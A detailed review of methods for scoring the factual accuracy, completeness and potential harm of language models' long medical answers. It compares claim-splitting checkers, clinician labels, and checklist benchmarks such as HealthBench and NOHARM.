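A typical sentence in a biography, such as "Michael Collins was a pilot", makes sense by itself and is either true or false, but much medical advice is different. Huang and colleagues applied FActScore's splitting method to an answer which said that if certain tests were rare or uncommon, the patient's doctors might recommend a specialist. The method produced three claims: that the tests are rare, that they are uncommon, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist."

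In the answer, the rarity of the tests was only a possibility, but the splitting turned it into two assertions. The third claim has lost its condition, and a reader who sees it alone can't tell who "they" are. Losing a condition can completely change the meaning of advice, as when "stop taking the drug if you get a rash" becomes "stop taking the drug".

Recommendations are also hard to check. A medical textbook may state that ibuprofen relieves a certain kind of pain but contain no instruction like "Take ibuprofen for your pain". "Ice is good for this situation" can't be checked without knowing the situation. Some statements of fact are a problem too. For example, no medical source could confirm "I spoke to your doctor".

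These faults can raise or lower the score. A judge will usually reject "the tests are rare" because nothing supports it. But Huang and colleagues found that judges sometimes accept a claim that is too general because many documents seem to agree with it. VeriScore avoids most of these faults by leaving out advice, but advice is often the part of the answer that the patient will act on.

MedScore, Huang and colleagues' method, rewrites each sentence as statements that keep the sentence's conditions. It gives a language model the sentence, the surrounding answer, instructions for avoiding each kind of fault, and eight worked examples. "If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor" should become something like "A person with [type of pain] should call a doctor if it gets worse", with the type of pain taken from the rest of the answer. The model leaves out sympathy and remarks about the conversation.

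Huang and colleagues compared the three splitting methods on 300 answers. Doctors wrote the original answers on Reddit, and a language model then added explanations and sympathetic remarks. The researchers used the same checking procedures for all three methods, so differences within a row of the table come from the splitting.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
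| Answers with no claims extracted | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Valid claims in three answers checked by hand | 14 of 75 | 28 of 39 | 9 of 10 |
| Precision, checked against medical literature | 45% | 63% | 65% |
| Precision, judged from GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |

VeriScore produced few claims, though most were valid. MedScore produced about three times as many valid claims from the same three answers. FActScore produced the most claims, but most were faulty, which explains much of its low precision. The answers were probably better than any of their literature scores. The researchers found support for 93% of MedScore's claims in the doctors' original replies, and they attribute most of the wrongly rejected claims in the literature check to a lack of relevant passages.

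The evidence that MedScore is better is fairly weak. The validity figures come from only three answers, and the researchers had developed the method on the same set. They also tested it on informal answers from Yahoo, in which people had marked the passages that contained medical information. About 65% of MedScore's claims came from those passages, compared with 60% of FActScore's and 82% of VeriScore's. MedScore scored higher than VeriScore only after the researchers subtracted points when a method extracted no claims from an answer that contained medical information. VeriScore extracted no claims from 54% of the Yahoo answers, so some penalty is reasonable, but the researchers chose its size.

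Rewriting can still lose something important. In one of the Yahoo answers, the writer had heard of people using laxatives to lose weight but did not recommend it. MedScore rewrote this as "using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss", which leaves out the warning.

### Starting from the reference answer

Factual precision starts from the claims in the model's answer, so it cannot detect a missing warning. Manes and colleagues start from the other side, with the must-have and nice-to-have statements that doctors prepared for K-QA. For each statement, a language model decides whether the answer conveys it, contradicts it or does neither. This gives two measures:

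- Comprehensiveness is the share of must-have statements that the answer conveys.
- The hallucination rate is the number of statements of either kind that the answer contradicts.

Suppose the doctors wrote five must-have and three nice-to-have statements. A model's answer makes twenty claims, and nineteen of them are true. The answer conveys three of the must-have statements, and its one false claim contradicts a nice-to-have statement. Its factual precision is 95%, but its comprehensiveness is only 60%, and it has one contradiction.

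Manes and colleagues give a real example involving Buspar, a drug for anxiety, and Zoloft, an antidepressant. One must-have statement was that taking them together may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin. A model's answer to the patient was that there were "no known major interactions" between the two. This answer omitted the warning and contradicted it, so the error counted in both measures.

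Split-and-check scoring might have penalised this error much less. Manes and colleagues attribute it partly to gaps in public medical sources, from which the model seems to have inferred that the combination was safe. A checker that searched the same sources might have found nothing about the interaction and marked the claim unsupported, as it would many true claims. If the answer had not mentioned the interaction, there would have been no claim to check, but the missing must-have statement would still have lowered the answer's comprehensiveness.

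The two K-QA measures need to be read together, because an empty answer contradicts nothing and so has a hallucination rate of zero. Neither measure counts false claims on points the doctors did not cover. Like the other scores, they are only as reliable as the language model that judges the answers. Researchers test that model by comparing its judgements with those of clinicians.

Manes and colleagues' results, from models that are now old, show that the measures can rank systems differently. GPT-4 with three example answers in its prompt had the highest comprehensiveness. It conveyed 67.7% of the must-have statements, with about 25 contradictions per 100 questions. The older GPT-3.5, given example answers and passages from public medical websites, conveyed 62.9% but had only about 15 contradictions.

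They also found that a long answer could still be incomplete. Google's Bard wrote 242 words per answer, nearly three times as many as the doctors, but conveyed only 62.5% of the statements the doctors considered must-haves. A recall target based on the number of supported claims would probably have given Bard a higher score for the extra words, despite these omissions.

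## How well do automatic checkers agree with clinicians?

Nearly all the scoring methods described so far use a language model to judge each claim. Researchers can test that model on answers that clinicians have already marked. In the most detailed test, the checkers missed most of the errors that clinicians found. But the clinicians often disagreed about what counts as an error, which makes the result harder to interpret.

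### What the clinicians marked

The answers come from *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026). Practising clinicians in young adult mental health and prenatal care wrote 108 questions, and five language models each answered all of them, for a total of 540 answers. The models include Llama 2 and OpenBioLLM, an open model with extra biomedical training. Both are now old, and current models may make fewer errors or different ones.

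Clinicians highlighted each false passage, explained what was wrong with it and rated its severity. They marked 225 of about 10,200 sentences (2.2%), or roughly one sentence for every two or three answers. They also rated missing information on a scale from mild to life-threatening. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as incomplete if it had an omission worse than mild, and 34% of the answers did.

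*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins University, found low agreement between the clinicians. To get more reliable labels, the researchers had five clinicians re-examine all 225 sentences. Only 86 (38%) still counted as factual errors. Of the other 139, the clinicians withdrew the error in 63, reclassified 37 as missing information, and treated 39 as general comments. They also changed the severity of 38 of the 86 remaining errors.

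Experts disagree about claims in other fields too. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts judging whether claims were true had an agreement score of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence for one claim showed that "most" states openly criticise the structure of the UN Security Council.

### Precision and recall for finding errors

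When researchers test a checker, "precision" and "recall" describe the checker and not the answer:

- Error-detection precision is the share of the sentences or claims flagged by the checker that are really wrong.
- Error-detection recall is the share of the wrong sentences or claims that the checker flags.

F1 combines the two with the same formula as before.

Suppose an answer contains twenty claims and four are false, so its factual precision is 80%. One checker flags five claims as false, and three of them are. Its error-detection precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 67%. Its estimate of the answer's factual precision would be 75%, slightly too low. A second checker flags four claims as false, but all four are true. Its error-detection precision and recall are both zero, but its estimate of factual precision would be 80%, the correct value.

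A checker can therefore give accurate average scores even if it can't identify which claims are wrong. Those scores may be good enough for ranking models, but measuring calibration requires a correct verdict on each claim.

### Checking the answers against 30 million passages

Huang, Dai and colleagues used MedScore to split the MedExpert answers into 27,751 claims. For each claim, a search program selected ten passages from 30.3 million in PubMed, medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. A language model read the passages and gave the claim one of four labels: supported, refuted, no evidence, or ambiguous (the passages conflict). The researchers tried four search programs and six language models.

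The clinicians had marked each sentence true or false, so the researchers had to reduce the four labels to two. In the main comparison, they flagged a sentence only if the model labelled at least one of its claims "refuted". The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, with the best search program. SciFact-Open is a set of 276 scientific claims for which researchers had already identified the relevant evidence. The first precision figure and the last column are calculated from the published results.

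| Test set | Share that are errors | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if a program flagged everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedExpert, original labels | 2.2% | 5.6% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| MedExpert, the 225 re-checked sentences | 38.2% | 56.4% | 25.6% | 35.2% | 55.3% |
| SciFact-Open | 32.2% | 67.3% | 78.7% | 72.5% | 48.8% |

GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 8% to 35% on the re-checked sentences because that set leaves out nearly 10,000 sentences that no clinician had marked. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 680 sentences in the full set, and that about 640 of these were unmarked. Those 640 count as false alarms in the first row and are excluded from the second. With the corrected labels and all the sentences, F1 would be only about 6%. The corrected labels account only for the smaller rise in recall, from 17% to 26%.

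F1 is a poor way to compare these sets, because it depends heavily on how common errors are. On the re-checked sentences, a program that flagged everything would have a higher F1 than any of the six language models. Recall does not depend on how common errors are, so it gives a more meaningful comparison. It was 26% on MedExpert and 79% on SciFact-Open.

Even the 26% may be slightly too high, because the five clinicians could see the six models' verdicts and reasoning when they re-checked the labels. They kept 22 of the 39 errors that GPT-5.4 had flagged, but only 64 of the 186 that it had not. This could mean that GPT-5.4 was often right, or that its reasoning swayed them.

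The precision figure for the full set may be too low, because nobody re-checked the unmarked sentences. Some of the 640 false alarms could be errors the clinicians missed. If one in ten were, GPT-5.4 would have found 64 additional errors, more than the roughly 38 it found among the sentences the clinicians marked.

Some evidence suggests that labels in such sets are often at fault. *DeepFact* (2026) reviewed cases in which a checker disagreed with the published label. On Factcheck-Bench, a general fact-checking set, the checker disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and the researchers judged that 32 of these labels were probably faulty or debatable. On SciFact, a set closely related to SciFact-Open, the checker disagreed with 29 labels. In 12 of these cases, the abstract supplied as evidence did not support the label. Experts could settle only 10 of the other 17, and they sided with the checker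 in four of those.

### Why the checkers miss errors

Huang, Dai and colleagues give three reasons why MedExpert is harder than sets like SciFact-Open.

Some of the evidence may not be in the collection. The researchers could measure this for four other sets, because each lists the articles that its labels rely on. The collection contained 90% of the articles for SciFact, where GPT-5.4's recall was 81%, and 81% of those for SciFact-Open, where recall was 79%. For HealthVer, a set of health claims from web searches, the collection had 42% of the articles and recall was 38%. For CovidFact, it had 14% and recall was 34%. The sets differ in other ways too, but recall was much lower for the two sets with more missing articles, which fits this explanation. MedExpert has no such list, and for some of its false claims there may be no published passage that contradicts them.

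Evidence in the collection can be hard to find among its 30 million passages. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, rated 200 retrieved passages from each search program on five criteria, including whether the passage was on topic, came from a reliable source and confirmed or contradicted the claim. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best program met all five criteria, compared with 2% for MedCPT, a widely used program trained on medical searches. Human annotators agreed closely with the model's ratings on a sample of 50 passages.

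Even a relevant passage may not match the claim's dose or patient group. A claim might say that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the passage gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. To compare them, the checker has to assume a weight and do the arithmetic. The checker may also have to compare a claim about patients in general with a study of men aged 18 to 65. Only 27% of the best program's passages matched the claim's scope exactly.

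One MedExpert answer said that dizziness upon standing is "also known as orthostatic hypotension". A clinician marked this as false because orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis, a drop in blood pressure, and dizziness is only one possible symptom. GPT-5.4 rejected the claim when given passages from the medical collection, which included the definition. It accepted the claim when given Google results, partly because a UCLA Health page used the two terms interchangeably. A reputable source can therefore mislead a checker, but some of the clinicians' distinctions are also subtle.

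The labels that GPT-5.4 gave show how it missed errors. Of the 86 confirmed errors:

- It refuted at least one claim in 22.
- It refuted nothing in another 14, but found no evidence for at least one claim.
- In 12 more, its only doubt was that the evidence for some claim conflicted.
- It labelled every claim as supported in the remaining 38.

An obvious lack of evidence therefore explains only 14 of the 64 misses. In more than half, the model classified the evidence it found as support. A passage that would have changed its verdict may still have been missing from the collection or the search results.

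### Is the limit structural?

Huang, Dai and colleagues conclude that the problem is a fundamental limitation of looking up passages and then judging claims, not a weakness of outdated systems. They argue mainly that replacing individual parts of the system did not help much. The table shows how many of the 86 errors each version found.

| Version | Errors found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, best search program, medical collection | 22 | 25.6% |
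| With MedCPT as the search program | 17 | 19.8% |
| With Google search in place of the medical collection | 15 | 17.4% |
| With GPT-5.4 set to reason for longer | 22 | 25.6% |
| With MedGemma, a medically trained model, as the judge | 14 | 16.3% |
| With Mistral Small 3, an older and smaller model, as the judge | 30 | 34.9% |
| With "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also counted as errors | 48 | 55.8% |

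GPT-5.4 did not find more errors when it reasoned for longer, although it used about eight times as many tokens. Medical training helped somewhat. MedGemma found twice as many errors as Gemma 3, a general model with the same design, but still fewer than GPT-5.4.

Mistral Small 3 had the highest recall, but the researchers attribute most of its advantage to lucky guesses rather than a better understanding of the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 also reviewed the models' written reasoning, and judged every step sound in 89% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but only 64% of Mistral's. The review suggests that GPT-5.4 usually read its passages correctly, so many of its misses were due to the passages it was given. However, human annotators agreed only moderately with Claude's judgements of reasoning (0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

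The limit may not be structural. With only 86 errors, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's recall runs from 17.5% to 35.7%, so the test could easily miss a moderate improvement. The set-ups were also quite similar. Each claim got one search and ten passages, and the model could not search again if the passages were unhelpful, whereas a clinician would. Huang, Dai and colleagues suggest more capable search agents as a possible solution.

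The question will be hard to settle without more data. The researchers describe MedExpert as the only public set of open-ended medical answers with clinicians' true-or-false labels and reasons, as of May 2026. *MedVAL-Bench* has error assessments and risk grades from 12 physicians for 840 texts, but these are spread over six tasks.

The last row of the table shows that results also depend heavily on how a checker treats missing or conflicting evidence. Counting both as errors more than doubled recall. In 38 of the 48 cases where GPT-5.4 flagged a sentence that was really wrong, its reason matched the clinician's. But on the full set, this stricter rule flagged about a third of all sentences, while the clinicians had marked 2%.

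The choice of which verdicts count as errors also changes the accuracy score. If factual precision is the share of sentences with no flagged claim, the answers score about 93% when only "refuted" counts as an error and about 67% under the stricter rule. The clinicians' original labels give 98%. Most methods in the previous section use something like the stricter rule, because they count every claim without support as a failure. Their scores are therefore probably too low for medical answers, even though the checkers miss many real errors.

 

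Checkers of general text also make more mistakes when they reject claims than when they accept them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two researchers labelled 300 claims from biographies and everyday requests without seeing the automatic verdicts. On the claims where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. *NewsBench* found the same tendency in its AI judge.

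The 97% is weak evidence that the checker catches errors, because when errors are rare, "supported" labels can be very reliable even if the checker misses most errors. On the full MedExpert set, about 98% of the sentences that GPT-5.4 did not flag were correct by the clinicians' original labels, but so were about 98% of all the sentences. A checker that flagged nothing would therefore do equally well on this measure.

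### Missing information is harder still

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the incomplete answers in MedExpert. They used three models, including GPT-5 Mini, and several kinds of instructions, from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question. The models' scores ranked a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one between 49% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On answers from HealthBench, where the labels came from a language model applying physicians' checklists, the best result was 66%.

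Giving the judges examples and more detailed instructions made them call more answers incomplete, but did not make them better at identifying the incomplete ones. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

Judges and clinicians who agreed on a verdict often gave different reasons for it. Across both sets, when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. The percentage is approximate because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also compared the reasons.

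### More favourable results

Other studies report better agreement with experts, but they set the checkers easier tasks. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) combined two checkers and counted a claim as true only if both supported it. One was GPT-4o mini, which read source passages and reasoned about them. The other was a much smaller model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. Eight people with a medical background scored 80 texts from 1 to 100 for factual correctness, with two scoring each text. The table compares the average scores.

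| Kind of text | Experts | Both checkers must agree | GPT-4o mini alone | Original FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research papers | 84.0 | 83.5 | 96.9 | 54.8 |
| Plain-language summaries | 88.7 | 88.9 | 97.6 | 52.5 |
| BioASQ answers written from supplied passages | 87.3 | 83.0 | 100.0 | 38.4 |
| BioASQ answers written without passages | 62.7 | 31.3 | 88.2 | 71.3 |

Requiring agreement worked very well for summaries and fairly well for answers based on supplied passages. But for answers written without passages, the kind MedExpert tests, it gave half the experts' score, and the original FActScore came closest to the experts. The score was probably low because these answers contain true claims that the reference material does not mention, and the smaller model rarely accepted such claims. The comparison used only 20 texts of each kind, and it compared average scores, which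 can match even when a checker flags the wrong claims.

In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2026) tested scoring methods on medical questions in English and Chinese, some of them with images. Medical professionals wrote at least two reference answers for each question, and experts rated models' answers. Language-model judges such as GPT-4 and Gemini agreed with the experts' ratings significantly better than ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEU, a similar older measure. This is good evidence for replacing the older measures, but the previous section showed that they are easy to beat. Ranking whole answers with several references is also easier than finding one false sentence without any.

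In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) asked doctors to compare pairs of answers. The questions came from users of an online medical assistant, and the answers were at most three sentences long. Three specialists in radiology and pathology judged four batches of 100 questions, with two doctors for each batch. For each pair, they decided which answer was more correct, more helpful, more likely to cause harm and so on, or whether the two were equally good or bad.

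GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same pairs, and their votes broadly matched the doctors' overall preferences between models. But they changed their verdict in 17% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. With those cases counted as ties, GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other 71% of the time. The published counts imply that the doctors agreed with each other only 48% of the time on the same six criteria. Doctors preferred opposite answers in about 6% of judgements. More often, they disagreed because one saw a difference and the other did not.

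The doctors agreed on correctness in 36% to 49% of cases, depending on the batch, compared with the 25% to 42% expected by chance. A checker that matched one doctor perfectly would therefore disagree with the other more than half the time.

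## How do current models do when specialists write the marking criteria?

Automatic checkers miss many errors partly because they have to find the evidence themselves. Specialists can make checking easier by deciding in advance what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid. A language model then only has to check the answer against those criteria.

### How checklist marking works

In checklist marking, specialists write a list of criteria for each question. They give each criterion positive points if it describes something the answer should do, or negative points if it describes something the answer should not do. A second language model, the grader, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, including the negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

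Suppose a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant asks which painkiller she can take for a bad headache with blurred vision. Both can be symptoms of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure and needs urgent care. The table applies an invented checklist to two invented answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A meets it? | Answer B meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get medical help the same day | +10 | No | Yes |
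| Explains that these can be symptoms of pre-eclampsia | +5 | No | Yes |
| Names paracetamol as the usual painkiller in pregnancy | +3 | Yes | No |
| Asks about swelling or pain below the ribs | +2 | No | No |
| Discusses painkillers without any warning to seek help | −8 | Yes | No |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −6 | No | No |
| **Score** | | (3 − 8) / 20 = −25% | (10 + 5) / 20 = 75% |

Suppose Answer A makes six true claims about paracetamol, rest and fluids, while Answer B makes five claims and gets one wrong, about how common pre-eclampsia is. Their factual precision is 100% and 80%, so Answer A would get the higher claim score even though following it could lead to the woman's death. On the checklist, Answer A misses the ten points available for including the warning and loses another eight as a penalty for leaving it out.

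### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known test of this kind, in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. In each conversation, the model talks with either a member of the public or a health professional. The National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports 48,562 different criteria across seven themes, such as emergency referrals, asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty. The criteria assess accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and instruction following, so a HealthBench score measures much more than whether the answers are true.

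Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the benchmark averages the scores over all conversations. Doctors wrote most criteria for a single conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these criteria to mark 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. About 85% of the criteria it applied were specific to one conversation, and 30% described content to avoid.

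The grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. OpenAI tested it by comparing its verdicts on whether a response met a criterion with about 61,000 verdicts from physicians. The measure of agreement is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met", so a coin toss would get about 0.5 at most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports scores of 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for the average physician. The grader agrees with physicians slightly better than they agree with one another, but neither score is high. The test covered only the 34 consensus criteria, so it does not show how well GPT-4.1 applies the specific criteria that make up most of each checklist.

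*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that differences between physicians and between criteria left 81.8% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. Some of this may come from the particular answer, and some from physicians who would give a different verdict on another day. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate these two sources.

Changing the grader can also change the score a great deal. *MeditronFO* (2026) had two other models mark answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores. On the full HealthBench test, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored the answers 6.9 points higher and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored them 16.3 points higher. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, the differences were 11.6 and 27.4 points. Yet Gemma's marks agreed with the physicians' about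 as well as the physicians' marks agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672). A grader can match physicians this well and still score answers several points higher than another grader does, so HealthBench scores are comparable only when they come from the same grader.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%, and o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in April 2025, scored 60%. OpenAI reported that the same two models scored 0% and 31.6% on HealthBench Hard. Doctors who wrote answers without AI scored lower than the models. When doctors edited the models' answers, they could improve those from the 2024 models but not those from the April 2025 models. As OpenAI acknowledges, doctors do not normally write chat-style replies, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well they care for patients.

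HealthBench no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical tests published in November, ran eight models on it, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. The standard deviation of their scores was four points or less, so the researchers dropped the test. These models may answer such questions about equally well. If physicians disagree about many of the criteria, a better model may also have few undisputed points left to gain.

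*InclusionMed* instead used HealthBench Professional (2026), a newer edition with 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. Physicians again wrote the criteria for each case, and the score adjusts for answer length. GPT-5.4 graded eight answers per question from each model. The table gives the median for the ten models that did best across all of *InclusionMed*'s tests, and individual results for five of them.

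| Model | Medical understanding | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Calculation | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.7 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.6 | 41.9 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 51.3 |
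| Median of ten | 60.5 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 69.1 |

All ten models did best on patient communication, and all scored lower on planning treatment than on assessing and diagnosing patients. The models' scores differed most on safety and ethics, but some of the low scores there may reflect refusals, because an answer counted as a failure if the provider's safety filter kept blocking it. The scores for calculation and patient communication are based on few questions, at most 34 and 32 respectively.

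These scores are shares of the available points after penalties, so a score of 60 does not mean 60% of the model's statements are true. The results for each type of criterion come closer to measuring truth. Weighted by points, the median model passed 72% of the criteria on medical accuracy, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 77%. The median was lowest, at 66%, for criteria on gathering and clarifying information, such as asking about a symptom the clinician had not mentioned.

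### Rating the danger of an answer

HealthBench combines how dangerous, polite and complete an answer is in one score. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured potential harm separately. Their test, NOHARM, uses 100 cases from ten specialties, based on requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. The researchers changed details to protect patients' identities, and specialists approved every case.

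To list what a doctor might do in each case, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug at a given dose. Twenty-nine physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the actions from 1 to 9. Three physicians rated each action independently.

| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity of the possible harm |
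|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | The doctor should do it | Leaving it out | Mild, moderate, severe |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do it | Recommending it | Mild, moderate, severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise it dropped to a lower level. For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of each other.

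The grader matches the recommendations in a model's answer to the list of rated actions and does not judge harm itself. Its agreement with physicians on this matching was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78. Using the list probably helps, because language models seem to rate answers inconsistently without one. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which the absolute scores given by different models agreed hardly better than chance (0.04).

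The main results cover 20 recent general and medical models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates and did not differ significantly from one another. Each case also had ten variants with irrelevant changes, such as an extra item in the medical history, and every model did worse on these.

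More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which do not lower a factual precision score. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing and so says nothing false. This adviser could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models.

Claim scores can miss dangerous advice too. In one NOHARM case, a patient who had reacted seriously to nivolumab, a cancer drug, with blue skin and unstable blood pressure, wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs. Gemini's plan consists mostly of instructions, which a method like VeriScore does not check. A method that did check them would still give the decision to repeat the infusion the same weight as the advice on how often to measure the patient's pulse.

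The NOHARM rates do not estimate how many patients would come to harm. A doctor would normally read the advice before acting on it, and the grader often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the request. The general models improved when the researchers asked for complete answers, so some omissions reflect how a model interprets the task rather than gaps in its knowledge. The rates can also understate harm, because a harmful recommendation does not count if it matches nothing on the list.

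However, a physician's review does not reliably fill the gaps. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians in general fields write plans for six cases each. The plans were better when the physicians could use GPT-5.4, but still scored below those of leading models working alone. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them.

### Law, finance and other fields

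Specialist checklists for long answers are rarer outside medicine. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 examples of 11 professional tasks in nine fields, including law, chemistry, finance and cybersecurity. One task, summarising a legal case from its court documents, takes a skilled lawyer more than ten hours.

Domain experts wrote or guided the checklist for each task. The checklist for a legal summary, for example, has 26 items, such as the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought. Each example has a reference answer by a human expert. One language model extracts the information on each item from the reference and from the answer being marked, and another compares them. Precision is the share of items on which the reference contains everything in the answer being marked, and recall is the share on which that answer contains everything in the reference.

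The best of 11 models had an average F1 of only 26.8%, although models wrote something relevant on over 67% of the required items. A reader who checked only whether a summary covered the right topics would therefore greatly overrate it. Strict scoring probably explains part of the gap, since one missing detail makes an item fail on recall. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, and current ones may do much better.

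### Does medical training help?

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that models with extra medical training hallucinated more on medical questions than general models did. They compared seven general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with four medical ones, including Google's MedGemma, on seven tasks. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. They used Med-HALT, a set of tests of medical reasoning and of recall of biomedical papers. Most of its questions can be answered by choosing an option or giving a short reply, so the result may not carry over to long answers.

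*MedHallu* (2025) found that general models were also better than medically trained ones at detecting medical hallucinations. In K-QA, the medically trained MedAlpaca did worst on both completeness and contradictions.

Medical models are often built on older general models, so these comparisons do not show that medical training makes models worse. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), three medical models hallucinated on 45% to 57% of questions, while the general model Llama 3.1 hallucinated on 21%. But the medical models were built on Llama, Llama 2 and the first Mistral, which are all older than Llama 3.1. A fair test would compare each medical model with the general model it was built on.

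In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested recent models this way and found that medical training almost always improved results. Their suite of 30 medical tests has an open-ended part, which includes HealthBench. Two language models mark most of the answers in this part. Of the 12 models tested on it, GPT-5.2 came first, winning about 64% of its comparisons with other models. Baichuan M3, a medical model from China, came third with 57%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gemini came first on the part with multiple-choice and other automatically checkable questions, but only eighth on the open-ended part.

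Kim and colleagues probably got their result because the general models were newer and larger, which helped more than medical training did. NOHARM reports that specialised tools that search medical sources can still beat strong general models.

### Do clinicians prefer answers with fewer hallucinations?

Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model paragraphs from medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer from each. Medically trained annotators found hallucinations in 19.7% of the 5,543 question-and-answer pairs, even though the model had the source text. The study defined hallucination broadly, including irrelevant content and failure to follow instructions. The annotators also gave 98.8% of the pairs the top mark for "plausibility", but they were rating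 relevance to general practice. The faulty pairs were therefore mostly on topic, but would not necessarily have fooled a doctor.

Clinicians then rated answers from eight models as good, okay or bad. Models that hallucinated less tended to get better ratings (rank correlation −0.71). With only eight models, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The clinicians agreed moderately on the ratings (0.57 to 0.61) but hardly at all on how to rank the eight answers to a question.

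Lists were especially difficult for the models. When asked for all the conditions in which a patient should not take metformin, a diabetes drug, six of the eight models left out real conditions or added unsupported ones. A rating of overall usefulness combines both errors, so readers cannot tell from it which one a clinician considered worse.

### What checklists and claim scores each miss

A checklist and a claim score respond differently to the same fault.

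| Fault in the answer | Claim score | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim on a side issue | Falls, if the checker notices | Usually unchanged |
| A missing warning | Unchanged | Falls, if the warning is on the list |
| One dangerous error among many true claims | Falls slightly | Falls by as much as the specialists decided |
| Extra true statements that do not help | Rises | Unchanged, or falls if there is a penalty for length |

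The first row describes the main weakness of checklists, which K-QA's lists of statements share. So neither method can replace the other, and a model may do well on one but badly on the other.

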